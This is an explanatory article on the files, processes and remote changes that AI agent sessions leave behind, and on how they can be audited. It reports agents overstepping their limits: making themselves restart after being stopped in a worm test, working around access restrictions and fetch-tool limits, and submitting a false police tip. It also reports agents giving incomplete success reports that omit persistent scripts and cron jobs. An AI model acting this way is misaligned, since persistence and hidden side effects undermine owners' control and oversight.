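# Undiscoverable artifacts and auditability across AI agent sessions

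## What an agent session is and what can outlast it

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by repeatedly calling a language model and carrying out the actions the model requests, such as reading a file or running a command. A session is one continuous run of the agent, from an empty or reloaded context until the agent exits or is reset or deleted. By default, the next session starts with no information about the last. But files stay on the computer's disk, programs may keep running, and a cloud account may hold storage that nobody meant to keep.

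A leftover is anything a session created or changed that still exists after the session ends. It is discoverable if a later session or a person can find it in the records and places they would normally check. The action behind it is auditable if a third party can establish what happened, when, in which session and at whose request. Developers and researchers have proposed several remedies for leftovers that fail these tests: a session can end whatever it started, it can leave notes for the next one, software outside the agent can record its actions, or an investigator can reconstruct events from traces afterwards. Most real systems combine these. The disagreements are about how far to trust an agent's own account and how long to keep records.

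### How a session runs

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, distinguishes the model from the harness. The model takes in and produces text. The harness is the program around it, which runs commands, stores the conversation, and starts and ends sessions.

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and most other popular agents share. The harness begins with standing instructions and a list of tools, adds the user's message, and sends the whole text to the model. The model's reply may contain tool calls, which are structured requests for actions. The harness carries them out, appends the results to the text and sends the longer text back. When a reply contains no tool call, the harness shows it to the user and waits. In the paper's example, a user asks Codex to fix an error in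 main.py. The model requests a command that prints the file, then a patch, then a run of the tests. The harness carries out each request on the user's machine before the user reads a final answer.

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) points out that an agent's output is more than its reply, because its tool calls change the machine. Each turn ends with a message to the user, such as "I added the file you asked for", but the loop doesn't require that message to list every change.

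The model keeps nothing between calls. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full history with every request, and OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless". A conversation seems continuous only because the harness resends it each time. Providers do offer some storage, but Anthropic's version, still in beta, deletes a conversation no more than an hour after its last use, so a session that starts a week later cannot load it. Codex does not use OpenAI's equivalent, according to Bolin, mainly to keep requests stateless and to serve customers who want the provider to retain no data. An agent therefore carries nothing from one session to the next unless something outside the model stores information and loads it again.

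The main such store is the transcript, the harness's record of messages, tool calls and results. Claude Code saves it as plain text in the user's home directory, in a folder named after the directory where the session ran. For other harnesses, *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) lists append-only text files for Codex and Qwen Code, a database for OpenCode, JSON files for Gemini CLI and an event log for OpenHands. An auditor examining several agents therefore needs several ways to read transcripts. The next session also doesn't automatically see a saved transcript. In Claude Code, somebody has to resume the old conversation or have the new session look it up.

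### What exit, reset, crash and compaction lose

A session can lose information about its own work before it ends. A model can take into account only the text in its context window, which holds up to a million tokens (word fragments) for several current Claude models. As a conversation nears that limit, the harness compacts it by replacing earlier parts with a summary. Tirmazi and colleagues note that the discarded details stay in storage but no longer reach the model. Going back to the full history for each query would be expensive. They estimate that condensing 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary for a single query costs $13 and takes about 26 minutes. Harnesses therefore carry the existing summary forward and summarize it again later.

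To measure how much compaction loses, the same researchers put 15,000 items into a conversation and ran it through Anthropic's compaction service, telling the service that later questions would only be about whether a given item had been on the list. The answers were close to random guessing. This test is harsher than ordinary work, where few tasks depend on thousands of arbitrary items. But a process number or storage bucket name is also an arbitrary item, and someone would need it to clean up.

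When an agent session exits, its context is cleared but its transcript remains. In Claude Code, exiting also ends background commands. Anthropic explains that if the user later resumes the session, the transcript shows a note that the command did not finish. Files and remote changes stay as they were. DataRobot's *Session persistence*, which documents an assistant for building agents, describes a less complete record. The full message list is lost when the process ends, and a resumed session gets recent messages and a summary of the rest.

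"Reset" means different things in different products. Claude Code's /clear command opens a new session with an empty context but saves the old one, whereas DataRobot's /reset deletes the saved session. OpenClaw is an agent that people reach through chat apps. According to its *Session management* documentation, a reset discards any system notices queued for the old session so that stale updates do not clutter the new one. As a result, news of a background job may never reach any session.

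An agent session that crashes has no chance to clean up. When OpenClaw shuts down in an orderly way, it writes a marker for each running session, and on restart it instructs the agent to check files, processes and external actions before continuing. After a crash there is no marker, so OpenClaw has to rely on its stored record of unfinished runs. A crash may also leave orphaned processes, which keep running after their parent exits and are adopted by the system's first process. *MemMux* (2026) reports an experiment that forcibly killed three Claude Code agents mid-task on a Linux machine. Three orphaned processes survived, holding 525 MiB of memory, about half of what the agents had been using. No processes survived when a terminal manager or the MemMux tool supervised the agents.

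### Where leftovers live

Leftovers differ in where they live and in what gets rid of them, and the differences matter more than the list itself.

| Leftover | Where it lives | What normally removes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project files | The working directory | A person or agent deletes or reverts them |
| Temporary files | A shared directory such as /tmp | A restart or a periodic cleaner, depending on the system |
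| Running processes | The machine's memory | The program finishes, someone stops it, or the machine restarts |
| Scheduled jobs | A list of timed commands that a scheduler reads (cron, on Unix systems) | Someone deletes the entry |
| Registered services | Definition files that the operating system's service manager reads | Someone disables the service and deletes its definition |
| Configuration and credentials | Settings files, often hidden ones in the home directory, and key stores | Someone edits the file; a key works until it expires or its issuer revokes it |
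| Changes on remote services | The provider's servers | A deletion request from an account with permission, or an expiry rule |

Restarting the machine stops running processes and deletes some temporary files, but it leaves scheduled jobs and registered services in place, and these may start the processes again. Deleting the project directory does not remove a cron entry or shut down a cloud server.

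An agent's undo function covers only part of the first row. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it and can restore it later. It cannot restore databases, deployments or other remote systems. Anthropic adds that rewinding does not reverse a shell command's changes to a file unless the agent had already used its editing tools on that file.

The classes also occur together. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected the final states of machines and code repositories where an agent had declared its task complete but had failed. The machines held changed files, installed software, a compiled application and running virtual machines.

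Records can also outlast a session, sometimes after the things they describe are gone. Claude Code can run a team of agents, and according to *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026), older versions kept entries on disk for teammates whose processes had ended with the session. Newer versions remove the team's configuration at exit but keep its task list.

### Four questions about a leftover

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls an agent auditable if authorized people can determine and verify what it decided and did, during a run and afterwards. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, break this into five questions about an action: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. A system can do well on four of these and fail the fifth. Someone who finds a leftover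 artifact, however, starts with an object and no known action, and needs to establish whether the artifact exists, where it is, which session made it, and why.

Establishing that an artifact exists is often difficult. When DataRobot's assistant resumes a session, it compares the files it was tracking with stored fingerprints and reports which have changed or vanished. It does not detect new files, including any that another session added in the meantime, because that would require scanning the whole workspace. Even a full scan would miss a scheduled job or a storage bucket.

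An auditor can know that an artifact exists without knowing where it is. For example, a busy network port proves that some program is listening, but doesn't show which directory the program came from or what restarts it. An artifact may also be stored in more than one place. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested memory files, in which an agent leaves notes for later sessions, and found that the text remained in the session transcript after the file was deleted.

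Tying a located object to a session is harder. A file has a recorded owner and modification time, but an agent usually runs under its user's account, so the user is listed as the owner even if an agent wrote the file. The link is weaker still outside the machine. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron and Gressel, 2026) starts from cases where people can observe the harm an agent did but cannot identify the session or account responsible. Logs can also be incomplete. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that passes a task to another agent, which then fetches sensitive data. The log shows the second agent's request but not that the first agent started the task.

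Li and colleagues gave five agents the original request and everything a predecessor had left behind, but no account of the earlier attempt or the reasons behind it. Compared with a clean start, success rates fell by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points on one set of tasks and by 20.6 to 34.9 on another. In 58.9% to 88.2% of the failed runs on the first set, the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning, though the same agents passed most of them from a clean start. The agents had relied on the inherited work to decide what remained to be done. The experiment can't show how much an explanation would have helped, because it withheld the earlier agent's history and used only work that looked finished but wasn't. It does show that an agent can misjudge inherited work even when it has the original request and everything the earlier agent left behind.

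Deleting something is also risky when the agent doesn't know why it exists. In one case from *RepoClean* (2026), a benchmark in which agents remove obsolete code, the model Kimi deleted an interface that the program still needed, then wrote a test to confirm that the interface was gone. The new test passed, but a test that had passed before the deletion failed.

"Why" here means only the request and the purpose behind an action, both of which a record can hold. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) traces actions back to earlier text in an agent's history, but warns that the resulting chains do not establish causal mechanisms inside the model.

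What can be found from earlier sessions also depends on who is looking. A person at a terminal can widen Claude Code's list of past sessions to cover every project on the machine, while a new session begins with none of those conversations in its context. A cloud session has access to even less, because Anthropic starts it from a fresh copy of the code repository, without the agent's settings and records on the user's own machine. An agent can also find sessions that a user browsing the default list would miss. That list omits sessions started by scripts, but their transcripts are ordinary files that a local agent with permission can search. Similarly, DataRobot's assistant puts its summary of earlier work into the model's instructions, where the user can see it only by running a command.

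### A constructed example: the watcher

The following case is invented, and simple enough to test each remedy on.

A user opens a session in a directory called testsite and asks the agent to keep a test website running on port 8080. The agent writes a watcher script that restarts the web server whenever it stops, and launches the script with nohup, a command that lets a program outlive the terminal it started in. It adds a cron job that checks every ten minutes whether the watcher is running and starts it again if not. It sets the variable PORT to 8080 in the shell start-up file, which new terminals read. It also creates a cloud storage bucket, to which the watcher uploads its logs. The agent ends by telling the user, "The test site is running on port 8080 and will restart if it fails." This is true, but it doesn't mention the watcher, the cron job, the change to the start-up file or the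 bucket. The user then closes the session, and we assume the harness does not stop the watcher.

A week later, the user starts a different server from a new terminal in another directory, billing. That server reads the PORT variable, tries to use port 8080 and fails. The user opens a new session in billing and asks why the port is busy.

The new session has shell access, and no notes or transcript from the old one in its context. Ordinary checks would give it roughly this:

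| Leftover | Does it exist? | Where is it? | Which session made it? | Why? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watcher process | Yes, if the agent looks up the web server's parent | Its working directory is testsite | The process list does not show this | The script shows what it does, not who asked for it |
| Cron line | Only if the agent lists scheduled jobs | The user's cron table | No record in the line | To restart the watcher; the original request is missing |
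| Start-up file edit | Only if the agent reads the file or traces the variable | The home directory | No record in the line | PORT=8080 gives no purpose |
| Storage bucket | Only if the agent reads the script or queries the cloud account | The provider's servers | The provider may show an account and a time | The script shows that it holds logs |

The user might notice the bucket first, on a bill, but the agent in billing has no reason to check cloud storage to explain a busy port. It will find the web server immediately. If it stops only the server, the watcher restarts it. If it stops the watcher too, the port stays free for at most ten minutes.

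## Documented cases of files, processes and changes left behind

The watcher in testsite is invented, but researchers and companies have recorded real agents leaving similar things behind: scripts that run endlessly, scheduled jobs, growing files and false entries on other people's websites. In most of these cases, researchers were already observing the agent in an experiment or a company was already reviewing its transcripts. None of the sources was designed to measure how often an ordinary session leaves something behind.

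### Programs left running

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe the cases most similar to the watcher. They ran six OpenClaw agents around the clock and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) rented from a cloud provider, with a 20 GB disk that kept its contents between sessions. Four of the agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. All could run any shell command, some with administrator rights, and edit any file in their workspace, including their own standing instructions.

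Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and controlled its machine. Other people, whom the paper calls non-owners, could also message it by email or on the chat service Discord. An agent could also act without a message, because OpenClaw prompted it every 30 minutes to work through a checklist in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, and scheduled jobs could start at set times, in their own sessions if needed. Both features had bugs during the study, and scheduled tasks often failed to start, so a forgotten job may do more on a working version than the experiment suggests.

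In one of the eleven case studies, a non-owner made four attempts to trap agents in a loop. In the first, which failed, the non-owner asked an agent named Ash to keep checking its file system for recent changes until there were none. Ash found one changed file, kept checking for about three minutes, concluded that nothing else was changing and stopped.

For the second attempt, the non-owner asked Ash to write the time of its last check into HEARTBEAT.md and to watch the file for signs that it had gone stale. Every check now changed the file, so the task had no natural end. Ash started two background scripts instead of looping itself, and announced "Setup Complete!" One script watched the file and the other updated it, and both were infinite loops with nothing to stop them. The non-owner then asked what would happen with ten such files. Ash correctly listed the problems, including wasted resources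 and processes that would be hard to kill later, and offered to build a more scalable version, but it left the two scripts running.

The same agent handled both requests, which sound much alike, but only the first had a stopping condition. That difference seems to have been enough to turn a three-minute check into a permanent process that nobody had asked for. The agent sees HEARTBEAT.md at each check-in, so a later session would find a fresh timestamp there, but it would have to list the machine's running processes to learn what was writing it.

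The third attempt left no program behind. A second agent, Flux, mistook its own Discord messages for those of another copy of itself, and the exchange ended after about six minutes. In the fourth attempt, the non-owner told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with a thought and a further question. They kept this up for at least nine days and designed a coordination protocol. They used about 60,000 tokens, a small fraction of what a single request to a current model can hold. Flux also set up a cron job, with no end date, to check for new messages from Ash.

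Shapira and colleagues note that in each case the agent reported success and moved on, and that brief conversational requests from a non-owner had become "permanent infrastructure changes" on the owner's server. Two of the four attempts left a program or a job behind, but that isn't a failure rate, because the non-owner had designed the requests to cause trouble. The paper's stated aim was to show that such failures exist, which requires only one example.

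Even on these machines, an investigator might have struggled to tell who or what had made a given file. The agents often got stuck during setup, so the researchers installed software by hand or ran a coding agent such as Claude Code or Cursor directly on the virtual machine. A stray script could therefore have come from the resident agent, a person, or a different agent run once to fix something.

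*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a worm on an isolated network of 33 machines. A worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine, and in this one an AI agent chose how to attack each machine. In two runs, the agent arranged for a copy of itself to come back if someone stopped it. The harness hadn't requested this, no prompt encouraged it, and it didn't count toward success in the experiment. The researchers removed each arrangement when it appeared.

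The paper suggests that the agent inferred the step from its general objective of keeping a working copy in place. If so, the finding applies best to requests with a similarly open-ended objective that a self-restarting process would serve well, such as keeping a website running, and not to requests such as correcting a typo. The paper reports two occurrences in an attack experiment, too few to estimate how often a coding agent would do the same.

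In another run, Guan and colleagues accidentally packaged a file of administrator passwords with the worm's code, and the agents used the passwords to spread quickly through the test network. After 80 hours the researchers stopped the agents by hand, but they missed one process that still had the passwords, and it set off a second wave of copies. The worm stayed contained, and the researchers left the run out of their main results. They had missed the process even though they had built the network, had full control of every machine on it and knew exactly what they were looking for, none of which is true of the user in billing.

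Outside the laboratory, a leftover process usually becomes known when a user notices it and files a bug report. Such a report can establish that one version of an agent left one program running on one machine, and the maker's reply may confirm the cause. Bug reports cannot show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many other sessions ended cleanly, some users never notice the leftover process, and several people may report the same fault. The MemMux experiment avoids these problems because it killed a known number of agents and counted the processes that survived, though it tested only three agents, which is a very small sample.

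### Files that grew without the owner knowing

Leftover files can cause trouble even when an agent has stored them where they belong. In another case study, Shapira and colleagues had a non-owner ask two agents, Doug and Mira, to remember all their conversations. Each agent created a memory file for this person and added to it after every exchange, without telling its owner.

These files are almost the reverse of the watcher. OpenClaw agents keep their memory as ordinary files and have a tool for searching them, so a later session could easily find these. The owner could have found them too, but had no reason to look. He measured the memory in use only because the non-owner, who was running the test, asked him to. Whether a leftover is discoverable can therefore depend on where it is stored and on whether anything prompts a person to check.

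The same non-owner also sent more than ten consecutive emails, each with an attachment of about 10 MB, until the owner confirmed that the mail server had stopped working. The experiment ended there because the non-owner had been communicating by email. The paper treats the memory file and the attachments as one attack on the owner's storage, but their effects seem to have differed. The attachments, roughly 100 MB in total, overwhelmed the mail server within one short test. The memory file grew slowly and broke nothing, so it was less likely to attract attention.

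### Changes on other people's servers

An agent may also be unable to remove what it has left on a remote service. In *Agents of Chaos*, a non-owner emailed the agent Ash a fictional password and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so with the non-owner's approval it wiped its local mail setup instead. This removed Ash's own access to the email, but the owner then found the message still in the mailbox on the provider's website. The owner had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

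When an agent acts on a website that neither it nor its owner controls, the people affected may not know that an agent was involved. The best-documented example is a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers this and other unintended actions by Claude models on real websites. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the tip. The company had set a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One of the pages was on the police department's site about unsolved murders, which has a form for tips.

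The model filled in the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page and asking the police to get in touch if this was relevant. Stan (2026) points out in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that they couldn't have done so, because the model gave no name or contact details. Anthropic's instructions had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, typing in personal details or making destructive submissions, but not from filling in and sending ordinary forms.

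The tip arrived at 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28, told the police on October 7, and published its report on October 9. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Most of the 81 days before the police were told had passed by the time Anthropic discovered the tip, so faster notification alone would have saved at most nine days.

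Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), an article on a small technology news site, reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs. If that is right, the police and Anthropic together had enough information from the first night to trace the tip to its session, but for 72 days neither knew to ask the other. The police had the submission and its time of arrival, with nothing to connect it to an AI company. Anthropic had a record of the test run, but nobody had read it closely enough.

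The accounts differ slightly on where the tip ended up. According to ABC News, police said the tip itself landed in spam and never reached homicide investigators. Novaknown reports that the tip entered police records and only the notification email went to spam. If Novaknown is right, emptying the spam folder would leave the false statement on file. Either way, the spam filter limited the harm and made it less likely that a detective would read the tip and become suspicious.

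The tip was one of several such cases. Stan cites a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form, none of which the department processed. Anthropic's own report lists four kinds of behavior:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
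- using link-shortening services to get past limits in the tool that fetches web pages

A shortened link is a small record on another company's servers, and that company would have no reason to connect it with an AI test.

Anthropic says the cases it has found so far in these categories had minimal real-world impact. Outsiders can only partly check this, because the company withheld the names of the organizations involved and some details, both at the organizations' request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It did notify each government agency concerned, so those agencies can compare its account with their own records. Anthropic has also turned off live internet access for its internal tests, which prevents new cases of this kind there but does not remove any entries that earlier tests may have made.

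Outsiders are sometimes the first to notice what agents leave behind. In September 2026, Nightingale Collective reported finding about 18,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a little-known German wiki, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The agents had been using the site as a message board during a web research task. The posts were public, so finding them took no special access. The group linked the posts to OpenAI because the agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, which is weaker evidence than a matching transcript. OpenAI responded that neither it nor the wider AI community has a clear standard for reporting such incidents.

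### Searching transcripts for cases nobody noticed

A company that stores its transcripts can search them later for cases that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much the results depend on which transcripts the company searches. The incidents occurred during tests of hacking ability. Claude had been told that the test environment was cut off from the internet, but a misconfiguration had left it connected, and Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organizations.

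Anthropic first used an agent to pick out the transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access. It scanned about 141,000 of them, found three incidents and disclosed them on July 30. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with the evaluation group METR, staff found a set that the first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. The transcript had been in storage for more than six months, and Anthropic might not have found the incident if it had not been preparing files for METR.

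The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

This is far better evidence than a collection of bug reports, because the number of sessions is known and nobody had to notice a problem first. It is still limited as a count of leftovers. Anthropic published the result on September 9, and the Philadelphia tip came to light 19 days later. The tip doesn't contradict the result, since Anthropic regards the later cases as significantly less severe, but it shows that a search for serious break-ins can end with a clean result while smaller things remain undiscovered. A transcript also records only what the agent did and what came back, so someone has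 to look at the other organization's system to learn whether an account, file or form entry is still there months later.

### How well agents remove what they inherit

Leftovers would matter less if the agent in the next session could reliably recognize and remove them. The nearest available test is *RepoClean*, the benchmark in which agents delete obsolete code. It has 200 tasks from 34 popular open-source Python projects. *RepoClean* creates each task by putting code that a project once deleted back into the current version, and keeps the task only if this makes a previously passing test file fail. On average, the correct solution removes 257 lines across 16 files.

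No agent session left behind the obsolete code in the benchmark, but the benchmark removes most of the clues to where that code came from. It replaces each project's version history with a single entry and gives all the files the same modification time. An agent therefore has to work out what doesn't belong from the code alone, as a new session must when it has no record of the old one.

The benchmark uses three measures. A task counts as resolved if every test file passes at the end. Functional recovery is the share of initially failing test files that pass afterwards, and it drops to zero if the agent breaks any test file that had been passing. Deletion coverage is |G ∩ D| / |G|, where G is the set of lines the correct solution deletes and D is the set the agent deleted. Coverage doesn't penalize excess deletion, so an agent that deleted the whole project would score 100%. The other two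 measures are included to detect this.

| Model | Tasks resolved | Functional recovery | Deletion coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21.5% | 67.6% | 71.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 17.5% | 72.5% | 70.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.5% | 67.4% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 13.5% | 68.7% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.5% | 58.4% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 1.0% | 23.1% | 14.3% |

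The better models found most of the obsolete code but still failed most of the tasks. Of the 1,201 unresolved attempts, only 2.1% deleted nothing. In 12.4%, the agent removed at least 90% of the right lines, but some test still failed. Every model also broke something that had worked. This happened in 115 of the 1,400 attempts, and in 72 of those the agent also repaired at least one failing test file.

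Telling the agents which files contained obsolete code noticeably helped only one of three models. On a smaller set of 40 tasks, the researchers gave the models the file paths but did not say which lines were obsolete. GPT-6.1 Sol's resolution rate rose from 15.0% to 27.5%, or five more tasks. Qwen3.8-27B resolved one more task and DeepSeek one fewer, differences too small to mean much. For at least two of the three models, finding the right files was not the main obstacle. The models also had to work out what the rest of the program still depended on.

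These scores don't translate directly to session leftovers, and it is hard to say whether leftovers are easier to clean up than the obsolete code in *RepoClean*. That code all sits inside one project, and failing tests show that something is wrong. A forgotten storage bucket is outside the project and makes no test fail. But a stray process is usually a single object that an agent can stop with one command, whereas the obsolete code is mixed in with code that the program needs.

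The researchers reran the same 40 tasks with instructions that asked the three models to repair the broken functions but did not mention cleanup. Deletion coverage, which had been between 50.0% and 69.7% when the instructions asked for cleanup, fell by 28.2 to 37.1 percentage points. The agents left in place much of the old code that they had removed when asked. This result probably carries over to the billing example, because the user who asks why port 8080 is busy has also reported a fault and said nothing about cleaning up. An agent could stop the watcher, delete the cron line, start the billing server and consider the job done, while PORT=8080 remained in the start-up file and the bucket continued to incur charges.

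## How a background process survives the session that started it

On Unix systems such as Linux and macOS, a program does not stop just because the program that started it has stopped. The watcher in testsite outlived its agent session for that reason, and the nohup command may have made no difference. A background process runs until it finishes, fails or receives a signal that ends it. A signal is a short message from the operating system or another program. Whether the process survives when a terminal closes or a harness exits depends on which signals reach it.

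### Parents, groups, sessions and terminals

A process is a running program, which the system identifies by a number called its process ID. An existing process creates a new one by calling fork, which copies it. The copy usually then calls execve to replace the program it is running with a different one. According to Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, each process also has a parent process ID, a process group ID and a session ID, which tie it to other processes. A new process inherits its group and session IDs from its parent, and execve changes none of the three.

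A process group, or job, usually holds the processes of a single command. If a user types "ls | wc", the shell (the program that reads typed commands) puts both programs in one group so that it can stop them together. A Unix session contains one or more groups, typically everything that started from one login or terminal window. An agent session is different, and may run commands in several Unix sessions or share one with the user's other work. A process starts a new Unix session by calling setsid, and its process ID becomes the session's ID.

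A Unix session can have a controlling terminal, the window or remote connection that supplies its keyboard input. One process group at a time runs in the foreground, where it can read the keyboard and Ctrl-C can interrupt it. The others run in the background.

A command run by an agent may have several layers of parent processes above it: the terminal window, the user's shell, the harness, and a second shell that the harness opens for the command. In the example, the watcher's parent is the second shell. Unless the harness keeps that shell open, it exits as soon as it has launched the watcher in the background. The watcher then becomes an orphan within a second or so of starting, while the agent session that created it is still running.

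### How a hangup reaches a process

The hangup signal, SIGHUP, dates from when people reached computers over telephone lines. Under POSIX, the Open Group's standard for Unix-like systems, the system sends SIGHUP to the controlling process, normally the user's shell, when the controlling terminal disconnects. Closing a terminal window has the same effect.

GNU's *3.7.6 Signals* explains that when an interactive Bash shell, the standard shell on most Linux systems, receives SIGHUP, it resends the signal to all its jobs and then exits. If the user types "exit" instead, the terminal has not disconnected, so Bash sends its jobs no signal unless it is a login shell and the user has turned on the huponexit option. Once the shell has exited, the system sends SIGHUP to the foreground group, but not to jobs running in the background. Diez (2017), in *Automatically "disown -h" all background jobs*,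 complained that a graphical program started in the background died when Diez closed the terminal window with the mouse, but kept running after "exit".

As a general rule, "termination of a process does not directly terminate its children" (POSIX Programmer's Manual, *_Exit(3p)*). This holds whether the parent exited normally, crashed or was killed. Besides the hangup to the foreground group, POSIX makes an exception for groups that become orphaned while some of their processes are suspended. Nothing would be left to resume those processes, so the system sends the group SIGHUP and then a signal to continue. An orphaned background group with no suspended processes gets no signal, even if it is using the processor or holding a port.

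### What nohup does and does not do

The nohup command starts another command with SIGHUP ignored. According to The Open Group's *nohup*, all other signals keep their usual effect, so an ordinary kill command still works. Some older versions also ignored other signals, but several reviewers of the standard objected.

It also redirects output, but only output that would have gone to a terminal. According to GNU's *nohup*, the output goes to a file called nohup.out in the current directory, or in the home directory if that fails. If neither file is writable, the command does not run. GNU's version also disconnects the command from keyboard input.

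Nohup does not put a command in the background. The user or agent has to do that by adding an ampersand (&) at the end of the line. Nohup also doesn't move the command to a new process group or Unix session, so a harness that ends the whole process group with an ordinary termination signal will end the command too. Because nohup replaces itself with the command it runs, the word "nohup" won't appear in the process list later.

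### Other ways to keep a program running

According to GNU's *7.2 Job Control Builtins*, Bash's disown command removes a job from the shell's list of jobs, while "disown -h" keeps the job on the list but marks it so that the shell won't pass SIGHUP on to it. Neither command changes the process itself, which may still try to write to a terminal that no longer exists. Under POSIX, such a write fails with an error, and some programs stop when that happens.

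Setsid goes further by giving the process a new Unix session with no controlling terminal. In the double fork, a traditional way to start a permanent background service, a process forks, and the child calls setsid, forks again, and exits. The grandchild belongs to the new session but does not lead it. Under POSIX, only a session leader can acquire a controlling terminal, so the grandchild cannot acquire one by accident. It also loses its parent as soon as the child exits.

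Tmux runs a background server that supplies terminals to the programs started inside it, so they still have a terminal after the user disconnects. A process set up through cron or as a registered service doesn't need to survive, because a system program can start it again from stored instructions.

| Method | What ends it | Survives logout? | Survives reboot? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trailing ampersand (&) | It finishes, someone kills it, or the shell passes on SIGHUP | Usually after "exit"; usually not after closing the window | No |
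| disown | It finishes, someone kills it, or it fails when writing to the lost terminal | Usually | No |
| setsid | It finishes or someone kills it | Usually | No |
| Double fork | It finishes or someone kills it | Usually | No |
| tmux | The program finishes, or someone closes its tmux session or the tmux server | Usually | No |
| cron | Deleting the line prevents future runs; a run in progress has to finish or be killed | Yes | Yes |
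| Registered service | Stopping it ends the current run; disabling it prevents the next automatic start | Yes for a system service; a user's own service may stop | Yes, if someone has enabled it |

Whether a background process survives logout can depend on systemd, the service manager on most Linux systems. Linux From Scratch, a guide to building a Linux system from source code, warns that since version 230 systemd has ended all of a user's processes at logout, even those started with nohup or setsid. An administrator can exempt a user by enabling "lingering", which also keeps that user's own services running. Some distributions, including Debian, turn the logout rule off, so the same background process may end at logout on one Linux machine and survive on another.

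The OpenClaw agent offers "durable" commands, which run as systemd services and survive a restart of OpenClaw. According to OpenClaw's *Background exec and process tool*, a reboot still ends them because OpenClaw doesn't register them to start again.

### Why a harness may never cause a hangup

The SIGHUP behavior described so far depends on a terminal and an interactive shell, but a harness often runs commands without either. To capture the output as text, it connects the command to pipes, which carry data from one process to another. Pipes are the default in Node.js, the JavaScript runtime that OpenClaw normally uses. The shell that the harness opens is usually non-interactive, and a non-interactive shell doesn't resend SIGHUP to its jobs when it exits.

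Whether a plain background command ever receives SIGHUP then depends on how the harness was running:

- If the user quits the harness but leaves the terminal window open, the terminal has not disconnected and nothing sends a hangup.
- If the harness starts each command in a new Unix session, the command has no controlling terminal, so closing the window doesn't affect it. The "detached" option in Node.js does this, as does the one in Bun's *Spawn.BaseOptions.detached*, which belongs to a rival runtime.
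- If the harness is a server or a desktop application, there may be no terminal at any point.
- If the harness runs in a terminal and its commands share its process group, closing the window can send SIGHUP to the harness and to everything it left in the background.

The last of these cases is the only one in which the watcher would have needed nohup to survive. In the others, starting the same script with just an ampersand would have been enough. A search of old transcripts for "nohup" would therefore miss many background processes, and an agent can leave one running without doing anything that looks like an attempt to make it permanent.

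This problem predates coding agents. SSH, the standard tool for logging in to remote machines, can also run a single command without a terminal. In the OpenSSH bug report *sshd orphans processes when no pty allocated*, dtucker (2005) explained that such commands don't detect when the SSH server has gone away, usually because they never check whether their input has ended. In the same report, d'Anjou (2008) interrupted a remote "sleep 40" command and found it still running. Process 1 had become the parent of the command's shell, and the process list showed a question mark in place of a terminal name. Riddle (2012) tried to fix the problem by forcing SSH to provide a terminal, but the terminal's control characters interfered with the program. Harness developers face the same choice, because a terminal would restore hangup signals but also mix control characters into the model's input.

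A background process that writes to a pipe can also be killed when the harness exits. If nothing is reading the other end of the pipe, the next attempt to write usually kills the process. OpenClaw's documentation describes this on macOS, where a command can keep running after the OpenClaw server is killed, until the command next writes output. Nohup doesn't prevent this, because it redirects only terminal output. A script may therefore run for months if it prints nothing, but only for seconds if it prints often. Sending the script's output to a log file is good practice, but an agent that does so also removes this accidental limit on how long the script runs.

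### What disappears with the parent

Historically, process 1, the first process on the machine, adopted every orphan, but Linux lets other processes register to adopt orphans among their descendants. The orphan's parent field then shows the new parent's number, and the orphan keeps no record of the old one.

In the forum post *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes* (2026), a user of the coding tool Cursor, working in Linux on a Windows machine, noticed that a new computer was sluggish and its fans were running at full speed. Four test processes had been running for 19 to more than 25 hours, each using about 100% of a processor core. They had no terminal and did not appear in Cursor's terminal panel. Process 2662 had adopted them, so a search for children of process 1 would have missed them. Cursor's support called this a known bug in which a wrapper around the agent's commands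 could hang, and a retry would start new processes without removing the old ones.

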